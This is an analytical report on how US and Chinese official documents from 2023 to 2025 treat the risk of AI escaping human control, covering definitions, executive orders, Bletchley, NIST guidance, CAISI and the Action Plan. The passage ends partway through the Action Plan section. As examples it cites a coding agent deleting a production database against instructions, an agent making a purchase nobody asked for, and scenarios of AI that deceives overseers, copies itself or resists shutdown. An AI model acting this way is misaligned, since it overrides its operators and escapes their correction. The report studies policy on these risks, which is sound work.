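# Whether Washington and Beijing officially treat AI loss of control as a real risk

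## What loss of control means and how to judge an official text

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry decades ago. Since 2023 it has appeared in official texts from the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build the most capable AI models. These texts include executive orders, leaders' speeches, bills, technical standards and essays in Communist Party magazines. They are hard to compare because officials use "control" to mean several unrelated things, and because the same sentence can bind a whole government in one kind of document but nobody in another.

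### What the term covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, offers the closest thing to an agreed international definition. It says loss of control occurs when general-purpose AI systems, which can handle many kinds of task, "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the text, while the United States does not appear on the published list of nominating countries. This difference matters little because the panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

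One example of loss of control is a scenario from the think tank RAND, retold in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). An AI system locks human administrators out of the computers that run critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a stop. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time.

If a criminal gang had ordered the AI to lock the administrators out, that would be misuse, because someone would still be directing the system. If the software had crashed and worked again after a restart, that would be ordinary unreliability. Bengio and colleagues put misuse in a chapter of its own and treat unreliability and loss of control as two kinds of malfunction. Loss of control differs from both misuse and unreliability in that the system gets around people's attempts to correct it. For that to happen,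 Bengio and colleagues write, the system needs the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

Loss of control can overlap with misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape control, after which no human could stop it. They set aside a slower, "passive" version, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. Experts disagree about the risk. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A government that says little about loss of control may therefore agree with the sceptics rather than have overlooked the issue.

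### From a deleted database to extinction

Even people who take the risk seriously use "loss of control" to mean very different things. To clarify the term, Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used as a stand-in for how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

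From this they derived three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. They give two real examples. A coding AI wiped a company's production database after people had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded loss of control" covers severe damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost, as in the hospital scenario. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and total, and human extinction is the main case.

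Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. All 12 scenarios exceeded the threshold, eight as bounded loss of control and four as strict. On that basis, they argue that deviations, including everything that had happened with AI by late 2025, fall short of loss of control proper.

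The numbers are less reliable than the vocabulary. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their two axes show a single measurement. They also concede that extinction is unusually easy to put a figure on, which may inflate its share of the concrete cases. The three degrees are still useful for reading official texts, because official definitions differ in which degrees they cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes the deleted database, though Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant it to. A 2025 US Senate bill lists AI that acts against its instructions, which is at least as broad. The 2025 edition of the international report was much narrower and required that there be "no clear path to regaining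 control". It was unclear whether a very expensive recovery would count under that definition, but the 2026 wording includes it.

A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) described "loss of control" as "poorly defined to date". When officials warn of it without defining it, listeners cannot tell whether they mean an AI shopping assistant that overspends or human extinction.

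### Three things officials mean by "control"

A government that promises a human will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon may have no view on whether AI might one day escape its operators' control. The promise is about who gives the order, and it would apply equally to an AI that always followed instructions.

Officials also use "control" to mean the state's control over what AI systems say to the public or over the supply of chips and software. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. A chatbot that repeats a banned political claim is out of control in the censor's sense, even though its operators can switch it off at any time.

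Only AI that escapes human direction counts as loss of control in the sense defined above. A single document can use the phrase in more than one sense. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage from China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of guidelines from the standards committee TC260, on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The passage is about terrorists learning how to make these weapons, so it concerns misuse. The framework deals with AI escaping human control separately. Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use "loss of control" to mean an enemy seizing a weapon, stolen information and near misses in air combat.

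Three Chinese words cause most of the difficulty in translation. 失控 (shīkòng) is the plain term for loss of control, and Chinese speakers also use it for a skidding car or a runaway fire. 可控 (kěkòng) means "controllable". It appears in official calls for AI to be safe and controllable, but also in 自主可控, a slogan about technological self-reliance, where it means that no foreign power can cut off the supply. 安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan and Singer note that this blurs the extreme risks that foreigners associate with "AI safety" into a much broader set of concerns, from hacking to political content. Depending on the surrounding sentences, 安全可控 AI can mean a model that obeys its operators, or one that runs on domestic chips and avoids politically sensitive topics such as Tiananmen.

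### Which texts carry weight

In the United States, the highest-ranking text is a statute, an act of Congress that can bind private companies until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order ranks next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), executive orders typically tell executive branch officials how to run their agencies, and they affect private citizens mostly by changing how those officials apply the law. They generally don't expire, but a new president can revoke them on the first day in office.

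In this report, a national security memorandum ranks just below an executive order, mainly because its audience is narrower and parts of it may be secret. The legal difference is slight. The Constitution mentions neither, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* describes the types of presidential directive as hard to tell apart. Any of them has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds under the Constitution or a statute. Agency guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, ranks lower. A president's remarks rank last. They may show what the president thinks, but officials need not act on them until somebody turns them into a directive.

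Official Chinese texts need a different ranking because the Communist Party stands above the state. The Party controls the National People's Congress, the legislature that passes the laws.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds companies and officials |
| Central Committee decision | The Party's Central Committee, about 200 senior officials | Sets the direction for every ministry |
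| Leader's speech or readout (official summary) | The general secretary, through state media | Gives officials a line to study and repeat |
| State Council document | China's cabinet | Ranges from binding regulation to general plan |
| Standards-body framework | A technical committee such as TC260 | Guides industry and may lead to binding standards |
| Party journal article | Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, and similar outlets | Explains the line, or airs one view of it |
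| Expert comment | Scholars and advisers | Shows what insiders are debating |

This order reflects political weight more than legal force. A speech by Xi Jinping cannot legally bind a company as a State Council regulation can, but it may be the reason the regulation exists. A document's title is also a poor guide. The Law Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) advises readers to check which body issued a document, because names such as "opinions", "measures" and "decisions" confuse even people who work with them. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg describe Chinese notices, decisions and opinions as not formally law, though officials treat them as law in practice.

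The rank of a leader's speech is the most debatable. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012), published before Xi took over, reported that statements by individual leaders carried less authority than documents that a committee had approved. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, still ranks collectively approved texts highest, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans. A Party Congress report goes through a year of drafting and several thousand proposed revisions, so the final text has broad backing. But Wang adds that Party rules under Xi now require officials to check that new regulations and policy documents agree with authoritative pronouncements, including Xi's own speeches. A sentence in one of those speeches can therefore affect documents written at much lower levels of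 the bureaucracy.

In Party media, the byline matters as much as the outlet. In the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, an unsigned editorial ranks highest, then a "commentator" article, then everything else. Certain pen names also mark a piece as the work of an official writing team. As a less authoritative example, Wang cites a 2015 article that Qu Qingshan, then head of the Party's history research office, published under his own name in a Beijing city newspaper. Wang reads it as an influential person's opinion, probably one of several in circulation, rather than the Party's position. The same caution applies to an essay on runaway AI by a named scholar, even in Qiushi.

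Counting words is a poor way to judge an official text. Many foreign analysts concluded that security had gained on other priorities because the word appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Wang objects that repetition inside one document shows little. It is more telling when a set phrase enters the Party's major documents and officials elsewhere start to repeat it word for word. Wang calls the rankings of Party outlets and bylines "general principles, not laws", and the same applies to the ladders above.

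### Five questions for an official text

A leader's rank alone doesn't show whether a government takes loss of control seriously, because even a very senior leader can say something very vague. We therefore also ask the same five questions about Washington and Beijing.

1. Does the text name a mechanism by which people lose control? An AI system might evade monitoring, resist shutdown or copy itself to other machines. "Unforeseen risks" is not a mechanism.
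2. Does it separate this from misuse? Many texts run terrorists, hackers and runaway AI together in one list, and the measures that follow may deal only with the people.
3. Who speaks, and with what authority?
4. Does it create a duty, a budget or a deadline? These cost a government something, which makes them harder to explain away as talk.
5. Did it last, and did anyone act on it? A successor may revoke an order, and a ministry may ignore a plan.

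The answers cannot be added up into a single score. A technical framework may describe the mechanism well but require nothing of anyone. This suggests that specialists inside the system understand the problem, but leaves open whether their superiors do. A leader's speech may describe the mechanism poorly but oblige people to act. If a text imposes no duty, that does not prove the government dismisses the risk, because a government can believe in a danger and still decide that slowing its own industry would be worse.

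Suppose a deputy minister in either capital tells an industry conference, "We will step up research to keep advanced AI from escaping human control, and we will stop terrorists from abusing it." The speaker clearly means AI that escapes human direction and separates this from misuse, but doesn't explain how the AI would escape. The statement has little authority, because a deputy minister's speech binds no one. The promise to "step up research" includes no amount of money or date. Readers couldn't tell that day whether the government would follow through. They would have to check a year later for a research programme, a line in the budget, or at least a more senior official using the same words.

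## The Biden administration's documents, 2023 to January 2025

President Joe Biden's administration wrote the risk of AI escaping human control into federal policy in October 2023. Over the next year it accepted similar language in an international declaration, which China also joined, and returned to the subject in a national security memorandum. Each text mentions the risk only briefly, but some of these mentions came with a legal duty for companies and others with a task for a new government institute.

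### Three dangers in one definition

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. It is the highest-ranking text of the period. Its main safety provisions apply to "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, works in a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety.

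Three examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model needs to fit only one of the examples, so on paper deceptive AI has the same standing as AI that helps to make a bioweapon. The clause also names deception as a mechanism.

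The clause is less clear about who does the evading. Its wording fits a model that hides its actions from its own developers, but it also fits a model that helps a trader hide illegal deals from a market regulator, which would be misuse. Under the order's next sentence, models still count even if developers have added safeguards to stop "users from taking advantage of" the dangerous capabilities, which slightly supports the misuse reading. But that sentence covers all three examples, so it can't settle the meaning of this one. "Human control" would also be an odd name for financial regulation. The more natural reading is that the clause refers to AI that escapes the control of the people in charge of it, though a federal agency later read it as being about misuse.

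Biden's order set out eight guiding principles, on safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Only the safety principle is mainly about dangerous systems, and the pressing risks it names are in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and other areas of national security. Biden also told the Energy Department to build tools for testing AI models, but limited that work to threats such as nuclear, biological and chemical ones. The department could test whether a model knew how to enrich uranium, but the instruction did not cover testing whether it deceived its operators.

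### What companies had to report

The order's firmest provision was a reporting requirement. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or planning to, had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training from attack. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it), how they kept those weights secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

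Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced guidance on such tests, the White House listed four subjects that the results had to include:

- help with biological weapons for people outside governments
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- using software and other tools to affect events, online or in the physical world
- "the possibility for self-replication or propagation"

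The last item is the order's most concrete reference to loss of control. A model that can copy itself to other computers is hard to switch off, because people have to find every copy. But the item could also refer to misuse, since a criminal could use AI to build a self-spreading virus. Including this item and the clause on evasion, about twenty words in the definitions and reporting rules bear directly on AI escaping control. The rules on foreign customers who rent American computing power, which Biden justified by the threat of foreign hackers, are much longer than the whole reporting requirement.

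Companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on these four subjects, but the interim rule did not require them to run any. A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself therefore had nothing to report. The reporting rules also gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a release, whatever the results showed.

### How big a model had to be

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. The order set no lower threshold for models that showed signs of deception. The drafters may have feared bioweapons more, or the reason may just be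 that a biological model is easier to recognise from its training data than a deceptive one.

A separate threshold in the order helps to show the scale. The owners of very large computing clusters had to report them if the machines could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would reach the threshold for models in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

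Training never runs at full theoretical speed, and at 40 per cent of that speed the same run would take about 29 days. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision typically used for training at the time, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them.

For a model of the time, a common rule of thumb estimates the training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. Meta's largest model of July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

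6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Nine months after Biden signed the order, one of the largest models in the world reached only 38 per cent of the threshold. The threshold was evidently meant for the next generation of models. Because the reporting duty also covered planned models, a company could owe the government a report well before it had finished the model.

The choice of threshold also made the reporting duty depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than on whether the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model. If Llama 3.1 had repeatedly deceived its testers, it might well have met that definition, but Meta still would not have had to report on it under the interim rule.

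### Bletchley and London

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented, including China and the United States. The countries attending agreed to the declaration on November 1, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

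The declaration's central sentence attributes substantial risks from the most capable models to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration also refers to potential harm that is "serious, even catastrophic" and "either deliberate or unintentional". Both governments therefore accepted, in the same words, that AI could cause serious harm without anyone intending it. A later passage encourages developers to be open about their plans for preventing misuse and issues of control.

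"Issues of control" is vague, however. It could mean anything from a deleted database to human extinction, and the declaration doesn't describe how control might fail. The governments singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as domains of special concern. The declaration mentions control twice in roughly 1,000 words, much of the text being about development, inclusion and the benefits of AI. It contains no binding duties. Governments resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks and to write policies that might differ "based on national circumstances", and they agreed to meet again in 2024. Britain hosted the summit and published the text, so the wording may not be what Washington or Beijing would have chosen alone. The better-known agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping, from November 2024, concerns only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

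Vice President Kamala Harris described the danger quite differently in a speech at the US embassy in London on the day the summit opened. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) gave two examples of what people call the existential threats of AI, cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons. Both involve people using AI to cause harm. She then argued that other harms feel existential to those who suffer them, such as an older man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or a father being imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. In her view, AI safety has to address the "full spectrum" of risk.

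That argument is a good one, since the everyday harms were already happening. But Harris did not list AI escaping human control among either the threats to humanity or the threats to individuals. The speech was not binding, but it shows that a very senior official could discuss human extinction the day before joining an AI safety summit and mention only misuse as a possible cause.

### The AI Safety Institute and its guidance

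Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech. The administration placed it inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The White House fact sheet from that day, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), lists the institute's first tasks. It was to write guidelines and build tests for "dangerous capabilities", and to carry out its own evaluations. It was also to prepare technical guidance for regulators on discrimination, transparency, privacy, recognising human-made content and watermarking AI-made content.

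Dangerous capabilities could include deception or self-copying, but the fact sheet names none. Two of the five subjects for regulators were about telling real content from fake. The institute's staffing is stronger evidence of concern about loss of control. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had researched how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, so at least one senior official at the institute knew the problem first-hand.

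The institute's main written product dealt with misuse by people rather than loss of control. Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to produce guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. That month the U.S. AI Safety Institute issued a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). A footnote reproduces Biden's definition of these models in full, including the clause on evading human control. The main text lists ways people might misuse a model. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, the list includes using one to "aid deception and obfuscation". Both nouns come from Biden's clause, but the list omits human control and has a person doing the deceiving with the model's help. An endnote excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety" from the draft's scope.

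The draft's method covers only misuse by malicious actors, so it cannot assess a risk that comes from the model itself. A developer begins by writing "threat profiles", each of which has to name a malicious actor, a capability and a harmful task. The developer then estimates the damage, decides how much risk is unacceptable and measures what the model can do. Red teams try to get past the safeguards as the malicious actor would. The developer releases the model only if the remaining risk falls within the limit.

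The institute recommended restricting access to the weights, logging what employees do with a model and, if no other protection is good enough, not developing the model at all. It recommended them as protection against thieves and disloyal staff, though the first two would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of a laboratory.

A second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025. It drops deception and obfuscation from the list of misuses and still excludes accidental harms, so neither version of AI 800-1 covers anything beyond misuse. The institute's staff did advise developers to manage other risks too, and pointed them to NIST's broader frameworks. They also called the methods for managing misuse "nascent", even though misuse was the better-understood half of the problem. But they were writing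 the guidance that the order had called for, and they built procedures for only the first two of the three examples in the definition they were given.

AI 800-1's narrower scope could have ended the explicit requirement that companies report any test results on self-replication. Biden had imposed that requirement only until NIST produced its own guidance on red-team testing, after which companies were to report results "based on" that guidance. If the institute had made AI 800-1 final and treated it as that guidance, then on a literal reading a document about misuse would have replaced the requirement. The Commerce Department could have kept the requirement by other means, so the outcome is uncertain.

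### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Officials came closest to ordering tests for loss of control in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House issued on October 24, 2024, a year after the executive order. The memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for AI companies and put it in charge of voluntary testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without a person directing each step.

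A more detailed instruction came with a deadline. Within 180 days the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. It had to check whether the models could

- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

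It could add other risks as it identified them.

The first two items are misuse. The third could be misuse or loss of control. A model that attacks a power grid on a terrorist's orders, without further help, is behaving maliciously and autonomously, and so is a model that does it unprompted. The same test would probably detect either, since it measures what the model can do. The fourth item is AI that builds more AI. This matters for loss of control because people have less chance to catch a fault if machines design and release the next system. A hostile government could also use such a model to produce cyberweapons, and "such capabilities" refers back to that kind of danger. Still, a model that escaped its operators would need half of the named capabilities, a far larger share than in any of the earlier texts.

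The provisions around this list give autonomy even less attention. The memorandum told the institute to publish guidance for developers within the same 180 days on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harassment and impersonation, the prevention of malicious use, tests of safeguards, and general risk management, but not on autonomy. It also told the National Security Agency to develop secret tests for cyberattack risks and the Energy Department to do so for nuclear and radiological risks, while several agencies together were to plan secret tests for chemical and biological threats. No agency had to develop secret tests for AI that acts on its own. Eight agencies were to give priority to research on AI safety, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. That research could one day expose a deceptive model, but the instruction specifies no amount of funding.

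Most of the memorandum deals with other goals, such as faster visas for AI specialists, more computing centres and power lines, better protection against foreign spies, and simpler ways for the Pentagon to buy AI. Biden's officials warned that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took this to be the main message and evidence that the administration took seriously the threat of losing the global AI race. That is a fair reading of the text as a whole, although the policy section also mentions that harm can occur "even without malicious intent".

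### What had taken effect by January 2025

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, 88 days after the memorandum. By then, only one of the duties related to loss of control was legally in force.

| Duty | Origin | Position on January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report large models, security measures and test results | Executive order | In force since early 2024 |
| Companies report every quarter under a permanent regulation | Rule proposed in September 2024 | Not final |
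| NIST issues guidelines for testing models | Executive order | Second draft, still open for comment |
| The institute tests at least two frontier models before release | Memorandum | Due by April 22, 2025 |
| The institute reports its findings to the president | Memorandum | Due by July 21, 2025 |

The reporting duty began on schedule. Raimondo said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department would carry it out through a survey under the Defense Production Act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The White House reported in a fact sheet on the order's first 90 days that agencies had used the act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to hand over information, "especially AI safety test results". Few models could have come near 10^26 operations at that point, so many of the early answers must have concerned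 plans rather than finished systems.

The department then tried to give the duty a firmer basis with a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions. The administration ended before the department finished the rule or the institute finished AI 800-1. NIST (2025) was accepting comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until March 15, eight weeks into the next presidency.

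Testing was further along than the deadlines suggest. In November and December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests included software and AI development work, which is close to the last capability on the memorandum's list. Both companies took part voluntarily.

### A deliberate policy or a minor clause

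Someone who thinks Washington took the risk seriously can point to how its documents changed. In the 2023 order, loss of control was one clause in a definition. A year later, the president told an agency to measure related abilities in actual models. The 2023 order also didn't need the clause, since bioweapons and cyberattacks were enough to justify its safety provisions. Adding AI that deceives its overseers invited ridicule in a way that adding another weapon would not have. It is hard to see why officials would have included it unless some of them thought the danger was real.

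The same documents support the sceptical case equally well. If Biden had signed the executive order without any reference to AI evading control, the same companies would have reported the same models, because the reporting threshold was based on the number of computing operations. The institute would still have existed, and AI 800-1 would have read almost exactly as it does. Very little would have changed, except that companies would not have had to report results about self-replication and the institute might have spent less time on autonomy.

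Outside readers mostly focused on other aspects of the order. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper on the lawful use of the Defense Production Act, attributes the order to worries about broader "societal harms". AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies it in the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to government rather than to private companies. Both descriptions fit most of the order's pages, but the reporting duty is the most important exception here.

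The sceptical view describes the administration's priorities better than the other view does, but those priorities are only weak evidence that officials doubted the risk. The models of 2023 and 2024 could not have escaped anyone's control for long. A reporting requirement and a plan for testing are sensible first steps against a danger that might arrive with the next generation, and a government that fully believed in the risk might have chosen the same ones. But the record contains no sign that officials were prepared to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. They set aside no money specifically for loss of control, gave no agency the power to hold back a model, and left testing voluntary for the companies.

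The only compulsory part ended first, when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. His commerce secretary renamed the institute that June. The memorandum, with its voluntary tests, formally lasted longer, and AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* still listed it as enacted in July 2026.

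## The Trump administration in 2025: the renamed institute and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and gave no reason related to AI. The order was one of 78 documents he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" in the opening paragraphs, and AI appears only where the list gives the title of Biden's order.

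Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House in March to report the revocation. The letter concerns an older emergency order on foreign hackers, which Biden's AI order had amended, and Trump told Congress that the hacking emergency remained in effect. Nothing in either document suggests that anyone considered the clause about models evading human control before cancelling it. The revocation ended a legal duty for companies but is poor evidence of what the new administration thought about loss of control.

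Three days later, Trump issued the replacement, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three White House advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy or might hinder it. A measure's effect on safety counted only if an official argued that safety helps dominance.

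Trump's order defines only "artificial intelligence", using the definition in an existing statute. It therefore has no equivalent of Biden's category of dual-use foundation models, whose definition included a clause on evading human control. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of the first summit. He told the delegates that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

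Vance argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance departments, but the cost of compliance may put a start-up out of business. On this argument, governments should ask who benefits when a dominant company requests safety rules. That is a sensible question to ask any lobbyist, but it concerns the motives of the people giving the warning, who can be self-interested and still be right about the risk.

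Vance did warn that authoritarian governments had used AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and had stolen American technology. All of these are things that people do with AI. He ended the speech on the same theme, recalling that he had held a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette and reflecting that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones (GitHub user lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). The comparison suits misuse but not loss of control, because a sword never acts against the person holding it.

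Right after mentioning the sabre, Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) reported in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He didn't say which concerns should stay. The speech did not bind any agency, but it did become part of the official line. The introduction to the Action Plan, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, cites the speech in its second footnote.

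The United States then refused to sign the summit's final statement, which China signed. The statement hardly dealt with AI risk, so this split is weak evidence that the two governments differ on the subject. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes the statement as a pledge of an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The think tank CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories, and finds that AI safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. People at the summit discussed loss of human control at side events.

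Washington gave no reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that US officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. Britain also refused, complaining that the text did too little about national security. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so weak. The episode shows that Washington disliked this kind of diplomacy. It shows little about either capital's view of loss of control, because a government could refuse to sign out of concern about dangerous AI, or sign without any such concern.

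Some American analysts worried more about the general tone. Gregory Allen, who runs AI research at CSIS, told NPR that there was some reason to fear overregulation, but that "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety could let China take the lead in that area (Shivaram, 2025).

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave his reason in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer have to put up with this.

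Lutnick gave no examples, and his complaint poorly describes the old institute. The institute could not regulate anyone, and its main guidance, AI 800-1, was only a voluntary draft. The word "censorship" may refer to the institute's early tasks on discrimination and AI-made content, which are unrelated to loss of control.

The list of tasks is more informative than the explanation. The table compares it with the main tasks the Biden administration gave the institute in 2023 and 2024.

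| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing with AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects named for testing | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Guidance for developers | Misuse, safeguards and general risk management | Security of AI systems, plus help with voluntary standards |
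| Guidance for regulators on discrimination, privacy and AI-made content | Yes | Not listed |
| Comparing American and foreign models | Not a main task | Yes |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models | Not a main task | Yes |
| Resisting foreign regulation of American technology | Not a main task | Yes |

The second row matters most here. Lutnick's statement repeats three of the subjects from Biden's October 2024 memorandum in the same order but omits system autonomy, the only one that bears directly on loss of control. Whoever drafted the statement may have worked from the earlier list and removed autonomy, but the other three subjects are common examples and could also have come from elsewhere.

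Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as" the three subjects, so the list is open-ended and does not ban work on loss of control. Officials could exclude loss of control by reading "demonstrable" to mean harm that has already happened, or include it because a laboratory can demonstrate that a model deceives its testers. CAISI's staff could continue studying autonomy but had no instruction to do so.

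One of CAISI's new tasks is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI from adversary countries. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that someone plants so that the system will later do what they want. The task is less related to loss of control than it sounds, because the suspicion is that a Chinese company or the Chinese state may have tampered with the model. The same tests might also reveal a model that behaved covertly without any tampering, but only if the testers were checking foreign models.

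### What the Action Plan asks for

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They called its contents "policy recommendations", so it ranks below an executive order, but it was the administration's fullest statement of its AI policy in 2025.

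AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains the full text of the plan's three parts. Most of the plan concerns faster AI adoption, data centres, electricity, exports and deregulation, including pressure on states with burdensome AI laws. Three passages relate to loss of control.

The first is headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It begins with an admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The officials therefore recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

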